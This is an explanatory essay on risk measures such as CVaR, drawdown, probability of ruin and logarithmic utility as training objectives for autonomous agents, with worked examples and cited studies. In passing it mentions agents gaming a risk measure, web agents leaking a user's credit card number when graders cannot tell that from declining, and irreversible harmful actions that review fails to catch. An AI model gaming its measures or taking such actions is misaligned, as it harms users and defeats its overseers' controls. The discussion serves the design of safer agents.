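# Path-dependent risk measures as objectives for long-running autonomous agents

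## Returns, paths and measures of risk

A risk measure turns a distribution of outcomes into one number for how bad they could be. Many risk measures depend only on the final result of each run of a process, but a path-dependent risk measure also depends on the order in which gains and losses arrive, so two runs with the same final total can differ in risk. Fund managers routinely use such measures, especially drawdown, the fall from the highest value so far to the current value. The subject here is whether designers should use these or other risk measures to train software agents that act on their own for weeks or months, instead of the usual aim of maximizing the average result.

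### How an agent learns to maximize expected return

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state, which is everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action, which, together with chance, leads to a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. The horizon is the number of steps in a run. For a trading agent, the state might be current prices and its own holdings, the action an order, and the reward the change in its account's value. For a language model working on a software project, the state is the files and the record of the work so far, the action is the next command or edit, and the only reward may come at the end, when the tests pass or fail.

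A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action from what it has observed. In most modern systems it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. Roughly, the agent runs its current policy many times, and the training program adds up the rewards in each run to get the return, Z = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ for a horizon of n steps. (Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the discussion below does not depend on this.) The program then shifts the parameters to make the actions in high-return runs more likely, and repeats the process. The goal is to maximize the expected return, E[Z], which is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes this as an instance of maximum expected utility, the standard rule of decision theory for choosing under uncertainty.

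Expected return is a convenient objective in practice because some policy that depends only on the current state always maximizes it, so the agent needs no memory of how it got there, as Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. They also note that an expectation weights outcomes only by their likelihood, so the best policy on average may be catastrophic on some runs. Language-model systems seem prone to this kind of failure. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) starts from workflows that answer correctly on most runs but occasionally produce a severe numerical error.

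### Two policies with different tails

Suppose an agent can follow either of two policies on the same task. Policy A gains 10 in 95 of 100 runs and loses 90 in the other 5. Policy B gains 3 every time. The expected return of A is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, compared with 3 for B, so ordinary training would lead to A.

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a policy exceeds in only a fraction α of runs. The fraction α is the tail level. To find the VaR at 10%, sort the runs from worst to best and read off the return of the run one tenth of the way up. In symbols, this quantile is

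Q(α) = min{z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α},

and VaR is −Q(α), because VaR counts losses as positive numbers. Of 100 runs of policy A, the five worst return −90 and the sixth already returns 10. Its 10th percentile is therefore 10, and that of B is 3. At this tail level A comes out as both more profitable and safer.

The comparison would not change if the five bad runs lost 9,000 each. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give an example from finance. The seller of a "naked" option, who holds nothing to cover the obligation, runs a very small chance of an extremely large loss, and VaR may not capture it. They see some benefit in leaving out extreme losses, because data on them are often poor and a measure that ignores them gives steadier estimates.

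Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which finance also calls expected shortfall, is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of runs:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ Q(β) dβ, with β running from 0 to α.

For policy A, the worst ten runs in 100 are the five that lose 90 and five of those that gain 10, so CVaR at 10% is (−450 + 50)/10 = −40. For policy B it is 3. CVaR at this level therefore ranks B above A, while the mean and the 10th percentile both rank A above B. CVaR also depends on the size of the losses. If the bad runs lost 180 instead of 90, A's CVaR would fall to −85.

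Textbooks often describe CVaR as the average of the outcomes at or beyond VaR, which is correct for continuous distributions but not when many runs share the same return, as A's do. The 10th percentile of A's returns is 10, which is also the highest return, so averaging everything at or below it includes every run and gives the plain mean of 5. Averaging only the runs strictly below it gives −90. The correct value, −40, is the average of the worst tenth of runs, made up of all the runs below 10 and just enough of the runs that gain 10 to complete the tenth. Sarykalin and colleagues set out this rule in detail. The finance literature commonly treats losses as positive and quotes the complement of the tail level, so "90% CVaR" there is CVaR at a tail level of 10% here.

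CVaR depends heavily on the choice of α. For policy A, it is −90 at a tail level of 5%, −40 at 10%, zero at 50% and 5 at 100%, where it averages over every run and so equals the expected return. A has a higher CVaR than B only when α exceeds about 71%. As α shrinks toward zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible outcome. Expected return and pure worst-case planning are thus the two ends of one scale, and anyone who proposes CVaR as an objective still has to choose a value of α and justify it.

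### Two paths with the same end

Mean, VaR and CVaR, as defined so far, depend only on each run's final total. For example, an agent that manages an account might take its value from 100 to 105 to 110 (the steady path) or from 100 to 150 to 110 (the peaked path). Both runs gain 10, so a policy that always produced the steady path would have the same mean, VaR and CVaR, at every tail level, as a policy that always produced the peaked path.

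Drawdown separates them. Let Vₜ be the value at step t and Mₜ = max(V₀, …, Vₜ) the running peak. The drawdown at step t and the maximum drawdown of the run are

dₜ = (Mₜ − Vₜ)/Mₜ and D = max(d₀, …, dₙ).

*On Control of Drawdown* (Hsieh, 2026) uses these percentage forms. The peaked path falls from 150 to 110, a maximum drawdown of 40/150, or 27%. The steady path never falls, so its maximum drawdown is zero. Some authors leave out the division and measure the fall in units of value, which would make the peaked path's maximum drawdown 40.

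In finance, a fall matters even if the portfolio later recovers or ends in profit, mainly because the investor may have to sell before the recovery. *Drawdown* (Goldberg and Mahmoud, 2016) describes an investor who trades with borrowed money, cannot renew the funding after an abrupt decline, and has to sell at the bottom. *The Temporal Dimension of Risk* (Mahmoud, 2016) studies how long a portfolio stays below its earlier peak, and treats this duration as a risk in its own right, separate from the depth of the fall.

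Drawdown requires a running value, and for many tasks outside fund management nobody has defined one. An account balance or a remaining budget will work, but a half-finished research project has no obvious number attached. The percentage form makes sense only for quantities that stay positive. Measured drawdown also depends on how often the value is recorded. An observer who recorded the peaked path only at its start and end would see 100 and 110 and no drawdown. Goldberg and Mahmoud make the same point about the stock market's "flash crash", a plunge and recovery within a single day that daily data do not show.

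Maximum drawdown describes a single run, but a policy produces many. One can average it over all runs or over only the worst ones. Goldberg and Mahmoud do the latter by applying CVaR to the distribution of maximum drawdowns, and they call the result conditional expected drawdown. Choosing a risk measure therefore involves two decisions: which number to take from each run (the final total, the deepest fall, or whether the agent survived) and how to summarize that number across runs. Drawdown is a choice for the first and CVaR for the second, so treating them as alternatives is slightly misleading. CVaR of the total return ignores the path only because the total return does.

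Ruin is the starkest of the path-dependent quantities. It means reaching a state from which the agent cannot continue, such as an exhausted budget. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, formalize it for an agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The agent starts with a budget B, each reward adds to the budget or subtracts from it, and play stops as soon as the budget reaches zero or less. The time of ruin and the probability of ruin within n steps are

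τ = the first t at which B + r₁ + … + rₜ ≤ 0, and P(τ ≤ n).

The motivating case is a clinical trial that has to stop if a treatment's harm exceeds a threshold set beforehand, for example by an ethics committee.

The risk of ruin grows quickly when an agent repeats policy A. If the agent starts with a budget of 50 and gains 10 or loses 90 on each task, a loss on any of the first five tasks ruins it, because its budget before the fifth task is at most 90. The chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even though every task has a positive expected return. An agent that follows B is never ruined. Whether A ruins the agent depends on the order of gains and losses. Five gains followed by a loss take the budget from 50 to 100 and then to 10, so the agent can continue, but the same loss on the first task would stop it before it made any gains.

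Limiting drawdown also prevents ruin when both refer to the same account. A drawdown floor k is the fraction of its past peak below which the agent's value may not fall. If k is above zero and the agent never breaches the floor, its value never reaches zero, and Hsieh derives survival as a corollary of the drawdown limit. Avoiding ruin does not limit drawdown in the same way, because an agent can lose 95% of its peak value and survive.

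### What the agent has to remember

An agent can maximize expected return without memory, but in general it cannot optimize the CVaR of total return that way, even though this CVaR depends only on the distribution of totals. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, give a small example. An agent first receives a reward of 1 or 0, with equal probability. It then chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that yields 1.5 with probability 75% and nothing otherwise. At a tail level of 25%, always taking the sure reward gives a CVaR of 0.5, and so does always gambling. But an agent that takes the sure reward after receiving 1 and gambles after receiving 0 ends with a total of 1.5 with probability 7/8 and nothing otherwise, which gives a CVaR of 0.75. An agent that maximizes expected return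 would always gamble, whatever it had received first.

An equivalent formula for CVaR explains why the past comes in:

CVaR(α) = max over b of {b − (1/α) E[max(b − Z, 0)]}.

The number b acts as a target, and the formula penalizes the policy for its average shortfall below that target. In the example, the best target is 1.5. An agent that already has 1 reaches it by taking the sure payment and has no reason to gamble, but an agent with nothing would fall short by 1 if it took the sure payment. The agent's best next action therefore depends on how far it still is from the target.

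The agent can track the outstanding part of the target as one extra number, subtracting each reward as it comes in, instead of remembering everything. The agent's observation combined with a running record like this is called an augmented state. *Saute RL* (2022) credits the idea to work by Ott in 2010 and by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, which showed that the best policy for CVaR depends on the cost accumulated so far as well as on the current state.

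For drawdown, the natural record to keep is the running peak, Mₜ. Suppose the agent on each of the two paths has reached 110 and must stay at or above a floor of k = 0.7 times the peak. On the peaked path the floor is 0.7 × 150 = 105, so the agent can lose 5. On the steady path the floor is 77, so it can lose 33. A venture that might lose 20 is therefore acceptable on the steady path but forbidden on the peaked one. A policy can distinguish these situations if it observes the pair (Vₜ, Mₜ), but not if it observes only the current value Vₜ. Updating the peak takes one comparison per step: Mₜ₊₁ = max(Mₜ, Vₜ₊₁). Hsieh bases his analysis on the same pair.

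The highest reward so far can reverse an agent's choice even when there is no floor to stay above. In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) consider an agent whose score is the highest single reward of the run. It has already received 6 and can choose between a lottery on 12 or 0 and a lottery on 9 or 7, each with equal chances. On their own, the lotteries average 6 and 8, so the second is better. But with 6 already received, a draw of 0 does no harm, and the first lottery gives an average score of 9, against 8 for the second. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) give a general method for handling objectives that depend on past rewards. They add whatever record the objective needs to the state, set the reward at each step to the change in the objective so far, and apply any standard algorithm.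 A full list of past rewards is always a sufficient record, but it grows with the run. For many objectives, including the maximum, the minimum and the average, one or two numbers are enough.

The measures discussed so far are static, meaning that they apply once, to the whole run. A nested measure applies again at every step, to the risk of what follows, so an agent using nested CVaR needs no memory. In the example of Wang and colleagues, nested CVaR at 25% values the gamble at zero because the worst quarter of its outcomes yields nothing, so the agent takes the sure 0.5 whatever came before. This policy is simpler, but its static CVaR is 0.5, while a policy with memory reaches 0.75. Wang and colleagues consider nested CVaR convenient for algorithms but harder to interpret, too aggressive in some cases and too cautious in others.

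### Objective or constraint

In training, a risk measure can be the objective that the agent maximizes or minimizes, or it can be a constraint. Under a constraint, the agent maximizes something else, usually expected return, while keeping risk within a set limit. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) surveys the field with risk treated as a constraint, and argues that a limit is often easier to state than a weight. For example, a traffic engineer can say that delays should stay under an hour 99% of the time, but would struggle to name a coefficient of risk aversion.

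The same measure can lead to different behavior as an objective than as a constraint. An agent that maximizes CVaR at 10% picks policy B, whose CVaR is 3, over policy A, whose CVaR is −40. An agent that maximizes expected return subject to a CVaR of at least −50 picks A. If the limit is tightened to −20, A alone is no longer allowed, but an agent that may choose at random before each run can follow A with probability 0.49 and B otherwise, which gives an expected return of 3.98 and a CVaR of about −19.8. A constrained agent tends to end up close to its limit, because staying further from it usually means giving up expected return. An agent that maximizes CVaR gives up expected return for any improvement in the tail, however small.

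Finance uses risk measures both as objectives and as constraints. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) cover both uses in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, and also impose several CVaR limits at different tail levels at once to shape the whole distribution of profit and loss. Drawdown is more often a constraint. Hsieh, for example, maximizes expected final wealth subject to a drawdown limit that must hold on every possible path, which is much stricter than a limit on average drawdown. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) takes an intermediate form, including ruin in the objective with a weight that sets how strongly the agent avoids it.

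### The positions

One proposal is to maximize expected return and put everything that matters, including disasters, into the rewards. Another is to maximize the expected value of a concave utility, under which each further unit of gain counts for less than the one before. With a logarithmic utility, an agent that starts with 100 prefers policy B, while one that starts with 1,000 prefers policy A. The remaining proposals are to optimize CVaR, to limit drawdown, and to limit the probability of ruin. A designer can combine these proposals, as many of the constrained methods do, but their advocates disagree about which should be treated as basic.

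Part of the disagreement is over time consistency, the property that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best later on. Godbout and Durand note that static CVaR lacks it. Another part is over wasted training data. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes the usual way to train for CVaR as collecting a batch of runs and learning only from the worst fraction α, so at a tail level of 10%, nine runs in ten contribute nothing. Another worry is that an agent might game the measure by satisfying it without reducing the risk, much as a seller of naked options can show a low VaR while exposed to large losses.

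Limited liability, which means that an agent does not bear losses beyond a certain point, creates a different problem. If an agent with a budget of 50 follows policy A and loses 90, its account falls by 50 and someone else pays the other 40. Counting only the agent's account raises A's expected gain from 5 to 7.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language-model agents. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of training on human preferences that maximizes average reward over the worst fraction α of a model's responses to each prompt, but a single response is much shorter than a month of work.

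## The case for maximizing expected return

Defenders of expected return hold that the reward should reflect how bad each outcome is, including disasters. Policy A from the previous section averages 5 per run despite its occasional loss of 90, while policy B always gains 3. If −90 is the right value for that loss, A is the better policy. An agent that still prefers B counts the loss twice, once in the reward of −90 and again in the rule for combining rewards.

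CVaR shows how large the second count can be. Half of the worst tenth of A's runs are losses, so an agent that maximizes CVaR at 10% values A as if the loss had a probability of 50% instead of 5%. If B still seems better, a defender would say that the designer has probably scored the loss too low and should raise it. A and B tie in expected return when the loss is 130 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 130 = 3), so a designer who prefers B must think the loss is worse than that, and can put the larger loss in the reward.

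Most designers make expected return the objective without arguing for that choice. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Thoma (2022) points to the standard AI textbook by Russell and Norvig, which defines a rational agent as one that picks the action expected to maximize its performance measure. Thoma thinks this practice deserves more scrutiny than it gets, but also gives one of the best arguments for it.

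### What the axioms establish

The formal defense goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They began with conditions that any reasonable set of preferences should meet. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply the conditions to an agent's possible histories, meaning full records of what it observed and did. The preferences are over probability distributions of histories:

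- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

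Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if each history can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the preferred distribution is always the one with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

The theorem does not imply that utility equals money or any other quantity a designer measures. In Thoma's example, a person prefers £100 for certain to a 50% chance of £300, which is worth £150 on average. The axioms allow this if the first £100 adds more utility than the next £200. They also leave open whether someone may be averse to risk in what they ultimately value, such as lives saved. Many economists take utility to be whatever scale represents a person's preferences, and such a scale can reflect any risk aversion consistent with the axioms. Thoma finds that designers of artificial agents usually take utility to measure how far the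 agent achieves its goals. Maximizing expected utility then rules out aversion to risk in goal achievement, but this interpretation of utility is an extra assumption.

The double-counting argument is therefore sound only for rewards on the right scale. A designer who assigns the loss −90 on that scale is judging, for instance, that a 90% chance of gaining 10 combined with a 10% chance of the loss is exactly as good as no gain or loss. A designer who has only added up dollars has not made that judgment and may still have reason to be cautious.

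CVaR conflicts with independence whatever the scale. Suppose that in 90% of runs the agent simply receives 10, and only in the other 10% does it have to choose between A and B. A plan to choose A then has a CVaR at 10% of 5, and a plan to choose B has a CVaR of 3. The agent plans for A, although it would choose B if it faced the choice alone, and the 10 it might receive instead has nothing to do with either policy. (If the choice does arise, it will want to switch to B, a problem for a later section.)

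People often violate independence too. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three papers for the research organization Rethink Priorities, describes the best-known case, devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both choices, the options differ only in that one has an 11% chance of $1 million where the other has a 10% chance of $5 million, so no utility scale fits both answers. A defender of the axioms can call this a mistake that designers should not copy, but it shows that independence is a substantive requirement.

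### When a reward can express the goal

Even a designer who accepts all four axioms may not be able to write the goal as a sum of rewards. The reward hypothesis, due to the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that this is always possible. Bowling and colleagues studied exactly what conditions it requires. The four axioms give a utility for each whole history, and a designer could set the reward at every step to the change in utility. But computing that reward may require the full record of the run, while most training methods assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

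For a Markov reward to exist, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. It makes the utility of a history that begins with step t and continues with h equal to

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is a discount that may depend on the step. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms together are necessary and sufficient. One consequence is that two continuations that are equally good on their own stay equally good after the same first step.

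An agent that cares only about its maximum drawdown, measured in units of value, violates this. Losing 40 is as bad for it as gaining 40 and then losing 40, since both have a drawdown of 40. But if it has already lost 30, losing 40 more brings the drawdown to 70, while gaining 40 and then losing 40 brings it only to 40. No Markov reward on the individual gains and losses can express that goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already proved that some tasks have no Markov reward, and gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task has one and construct it if so.

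Adding the running peak and the largest fall so far to the state removes this obstacle, and Bowling and colleagues suggest the same kind of fix for an agent with a penalty on variance. A defender of expected return can therefore accept many path-dependent goals by writing them into the reward. CVaR is harder to write into the reward. The target formula in the previous section turns it into an expected value for any single task, but the best target changes with the task, so no fixed reward reproduces CVaR's rankings across tasks.

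### The argument from many copies

Another argument is meant for people who are not persuaded by the axioms. Developers usually run an agent many times. Suppose 1,000 copies each perform one task and fail independently. If they all follow B, the total return is 3,000. If they all follow A, the expected total is 5,000, and the total falls below 3,000 only if more than 70 copies fail. On average 50 fail, and the chance of more than 70 failing is about 0.2%. (With 100 copies, the chance that A does worse than B is about 13%.) Having all 1,000 copies follow B therefore lowers the developer's average return by 2 per task to avoid a shortfall that almost never happens.

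Thoma illustrates the argument with choices about saving lives. A rescue center can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But suppose someone must set one policy for 100 such choices with independent outcomes. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. In a second case, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such choices, always staying kills 300 people on average, while always changing lanes kills 200 on average, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than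 250.

The same reasoning can apply within one long run. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept 100. Each toss gains $125 on average, and the chance of an overall loss after 100 tosses is about 7%. An agent that makes thousands of small, independent decisions in a month has a similar reason to be risk-neutral about each one. This reasoning requires that gains and losses add up, rather than multiply what the agent has, and that no early loss ends the run. The second condition fails for an agent that starts with a budget of 50 and follows A.

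Whether copies fail independently matters most. Copies of one model share its flaws, and a bad update or a successful attack may affect all of them at once. Suppose that in 1% of cases a common fault makes every copy of A lose 90, and that otherwise each copy fails independently with a probability of about 4%. Each copy still fails 5% of the time and gains 5 on average, but the developer has a 1% chance of losing 90,000 with 1,000 copies, or 90 million with a million. For a very large number of independent copies, the CVaR at 5% of the average gain per copy approaches 5. With the common fault it approaches −13, and adding copies cannot raise it above that.

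Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, prove a general version of this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They show that as a fleet grows, independent losses average out but a common shock stays in the tail at full size. In their simulation, a single agent needs a buffer of $2,245 to cover its losses at the 99% level. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs $153, but if the agents share a model, each needs $782. The parameters are illustrative, so only the pattern carries over to real systems.

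How much this weakens the case for expected return depends on why someone accepted it. The common fault doesn't change the expected total, so a developer who values every unit of the total equally should still choose A. Everyone else was attracted to neutrality because they were nearly certain to come out ahead, and correlation removes that near-certainty. Training each copy to maximize its own CVaR is a poor response, because a copy's own returns have the same distribution, and so the same CVaR, whether or not its failures are shared. A developer who worries about common faults would do better to measure risk across the whole fleet, and to use different models or limit what a single fault can affect.

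### Whose attitude to risk

The many-copies argument takes the developer's point of view. An individual user may run the agent only once, on something important, and never get the average result. Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom an artificial agent acts for. An agent that acts for the user should sometimes be as cautious as a thoughtful user would be, perhaps with a risk setting the user can adjust, while one that acts for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral because they settle many choices at once. The user who prefers the certain rescue gains nothing from the developer's neutrality, since the odds in that user's own case don't change.

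Thoma does not settle whether agents should act for users or for developers. Acting for users respects reasonable disagreement about risk, but almost certainly produces worse results overall. Acting for developers imposes choices that many users would reject, and gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. The usual practice of maximizing an expectation implicitly adopts the developer's perspective.

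Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an agent's attitude to risk should depend on what kind of product it is. A proxy agent represents its user, for example by writing emails or arranging meetings, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is there to get good results, so developers can set its attitude or offer a few choices, much as a pension provider offers conservative and aggressive portfolios. The distinction matters because most people are averse to risk. In Holt and Laury's lottery-choice experiments, 56–81% of participants were risk averse and 13–29% were risk neutral. But such measurements are a weak basis for training. Clatterbuck and colleagues find that hypothetical choices between lotteries predict real behavior poorly, and that different methods of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results for the same person.

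When a developer does not know the user's attitude to risk, one proposal, from the philosopher Lara Buchak, is to assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. A carpool driver, for example, needs the passengers' permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to arrive late because of fixing them. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this proposal gives less weight to missed gains than to losses, which already assumes strong risk aversion. A client also loses out when an overcautious adviser misses a good return.

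An agent also should not simply follow its user's attitude to risk when other people bear the consequences. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger so averse to being late that the car drives 30 miles per hour over the limit, which makes a crash more likely. They recommend that developers limit the risk attitudes an agent can adopt, whatever its user wants. This seems right, and it applies equally to a designer's choice of risk measure, because CVaR for lateness does not measure the risk of crashes unless crashes are part of the return.

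### Limits outside the objective

Many people who favor maximizing expected return would still forbid some actions that raise it. They would have the agent maximize expected return among the actions available to it, and use a separate set of rules to determine which actions are available. For example, a trading agent might not have permission to borrow, and a coding agent might not have credentials for the production database.

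Removing an action does not change the ranking of the remaining ones, so it is compatible with all the axioms. A limit on average harm, however, can violate independence. Suppose one plan gains 10 and does 2 units of damage, another gains 5 and does none, and the limit is an average of 1 unit. Only the second plan is allowed. But if a coin toss first sends half of all runs to some harmless task, the first plan's average damage falls to 1 unit, so it meets the limit and becomes the better choice. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that constraints on expected totals can violate both independence and continuity.

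Continuity also explains why a penalty cannot replace a ban. It implies that any disaster is worth risking for some gain if the probability is low enough. Defenders of expected return accept this, as do people who risk a fatal crash by driving to work. But Nagaraj and Lee note that a designer who wants an action to be "not for sale" cannot achieve that with a finite penalty, because a large enough gain will outweigh it.

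They also argue that where harm is irreversible, reviewing actions and reversing their effects cannot replace prevention. Their model divides an agent's financial harm into a recoverable part, which more review and better means of reversal can shrink toward zero, and an irreversible part, which only prevention reduces. If irreversible losses are at least θ in size and have probability p per session, then without prevention the average loss over the worst fraction α of sessions is at least

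θ × min(1, p/α),

however much the operator spends on review and reversal. With θ = $50,000, p of about 0.6% and α = 1%, this is nearly $30,000, against a tolerance of $2,500. The simulated figure is about $148,000, because many of the losses are much larger than the minimum.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the conclusion assumes review never catches an irreversible action in time. If review stops a share q of these actions, the bound is multiplied by 1 − q, and review can partly replace prevention. With their illustrative numbers, review would have to stop more than 98% of them to meet the tolerance. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) tested checks that pause a language-model agent before a tool call if information or authorization is missing. Across 144 scenarios and seven model families, the checks blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions, with usability of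 75–92% on authorized tasks. The scenarios differ from those in Nagaraj and Lee's model, but the results suggest that checking each action is a much weaker safeguard than withholding permission from the agent. The gap is more serious at scale. In a separate simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, review alone leaves about 660 irreversible events per million sessions.

The result concerns the controls around an agent and would also hold for an agent that maximized CVaR, so none of this shows that the agent should maximize expected return within its limits.

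### Losses without a price and losses never seen

The case for expected return assumes that the reward measures how bad each outcome is, but rewards often fall far short of this. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that graders for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. An agent trained on such scores has no reason to avoid the leak, and whenever a guess might succeed, it will do better by guessing than by stopping to ask. Maximizing CVaR on the same scores would not help it distinguish the two failures, because CVaR is calculated from those scores.

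Some harms may have no defensible price. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no exchange rate converts an exposed customer record into dollars or into a breach of regulations, and that choosing one hides a value judgment inside a constant. They prefer a separate limit for each kind of harm. A defender can answer that setting limits involves the same judgment, since tightening a limit has downsides and a designer has to stop somewhere. Nagaraj and Lee in fact calculate the extra controls needed to tighten each limit slightly. Still, a company's privacy office may find it easier to say how much exposure is too much than to name a price per record.

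Assigning the correct penalty to a loss doesn't help if the loss never occurs in training. Suppose a policy gains 10 on almost every run but loses 100,000 once in 10,000 runs, so its true average is about zero. In 1,000 training runs, the chance of seeing no loss is about 90%. The estimated average is then 10, and so is the estimated CVaR at every tail level. Training with either objective can't account for an event missing from the data. Designers who foresee the event can add it to simulations, but they then need its probability. Nagaraj and Lee warn that data on rare harms are scarce and that attackers change their methods.

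An operator can ban an action without putting a value on the harm it might do or estimating the probability of that harm, which is the main advantage of a ban over every objective discussed here. But someone must identify the dangerous action in advance. This is hard because tool calls that are safe individually can do harm in sequence, as documented in work cited by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian. Some dangerous actions are also part of the agent's job. For example, an agent that pays invoices must be allowed to send money. Its operator can cap the size of each payment, but choosing the cap requires deciding how large a loss the work is worth.

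## The case for valuing each further gain less

A designer can make an expected-utility maximizer cautious by making its utility a concave function of its wealth. A loss then lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. The agent's preferences still satisfy all four axioms from the previous section, and the designer needs no separate risk measure.

As noted in the first section, an agent with logarithmic utility prefers the safe policy B if it starts with 100 and the risky policy A if it starts with 1,000. The poorer agent values A the same as having 97.6 for sure, so it would pay 2 to avoid A. The richer agent values A the same as having 1,004.7 for sure, which is more than the 1,003 it would have under B. CVaR gives A the same score in both cases, although A's loss of 90 takes 90% of the poorer agent's wealth and only 9% of the richer one's.

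This kind of caution is not path-dependent. The steady and peaked paths from the first section both end at 110, so they have the same utility. The agent must observe its current wealth, which determines how much a loss would reduce its utility. Otherwise training is ordinary, with the change in utility as the reward at each step.

The designer still has to choose a concave function. The best-known argument for the logarithm starts from a game of repeated coin tosses.

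### The coin game

A player starts with 100 and bets on a fair coin each round. Heads raises the player's wealth by 50%, and tails cuts it by 40%. On average, a round multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. A player who maximizes expected wealth should keep playing forever.

Most players who stake all their wealth every round lose nearly everything. Heads multiplies wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6, so one of each, in either order, multiplies it by 0.9, a loss of 10% over two rounds or about 5% a round. For a player who starts with 100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but only one player in four is ahead. After 1,000 rounds expected wealth is about 10²³, while the median player has far less than a trillionth of a cent. Only about one player in 7,000 has more than the initial 100, and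 an even smaller number of enormous fortunes accounts for the average.

The game becomes more interesting if the player can stake only a fraction f of current wealth each round. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. Over a long game about half the tosses are heads, so the typical growth per round, on a logarithmic scale, is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²).

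The growth rate g(f) is largest when 0.1 − 0.4f = 0, which gives f = 25%. Wealth then typically grows by a factor of √1.0125 a round, or about 0.6%. The engineer John Kelly published the general rule in 1956, and the stake that maximizes long-run growth is named after him. A player with logarithmic utility chooses the same stake, because g(f) is also the expected change in the logarithm of wealth.

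| Stake each round | Growth of the mean | Growth of the typical player |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 25% (Kelly) | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 100% | 5% | −5% |

Mean wealth keeps rising with the stake, but the typical player gains nothing from staking half their wealth and loses from staking more. Halving the Kelly stake reduces growth by only about a quarter, so a player who is unsure of the odds is better off staking too little than too much.

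### Growth over time as the goal

The physicist Ole Peters, who made the coin game well known, and his colleagues have built a research program called ergodicity economics on this gap between the mean and the typical player. They call a quantity ergodic if its average over many players at one moment equals its average over one player's long history. Gains in the coin game are not ergodic. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2026) argue that the average over many players is irrelevant to an individual, who has no access to the other players' winnings. They propose choosing the option that, with a probability approaching one as time passes, will leave the agent richer than any other option would.

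For many processes, this rule is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with a particular utility function, which rescales wealth so that gains have the same distribution at every step, however much the agent already has. If s(x) is the size of the random fluctuations at wealth x, the slope of this function must be proportional to 1/s(x). If fluctuations are the same size at every level of wealth, utility is linear and the agent should maximize expected wealth. If they are proportional to wealth, as in the coin game, utility is logarithmic. Peters and Adamou also show that some processes have no such function, because it exists only when the average drift and the fluctuations satisfy a specific relation.

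On this view, how cautious an agent should be depends much more on its circumstances than on any built-in attitude to risk. This seems useful for deciding when ordinary training to maximize expected return is good enough. If an agent fixes software bugs and each success or failure changes a score without affecting the next task, maximizing expected return already maximizes growth. But if an agent reinvests its budget, each loss leaves it less to invest afterwards, and the same objective can lead it to stake far too much.

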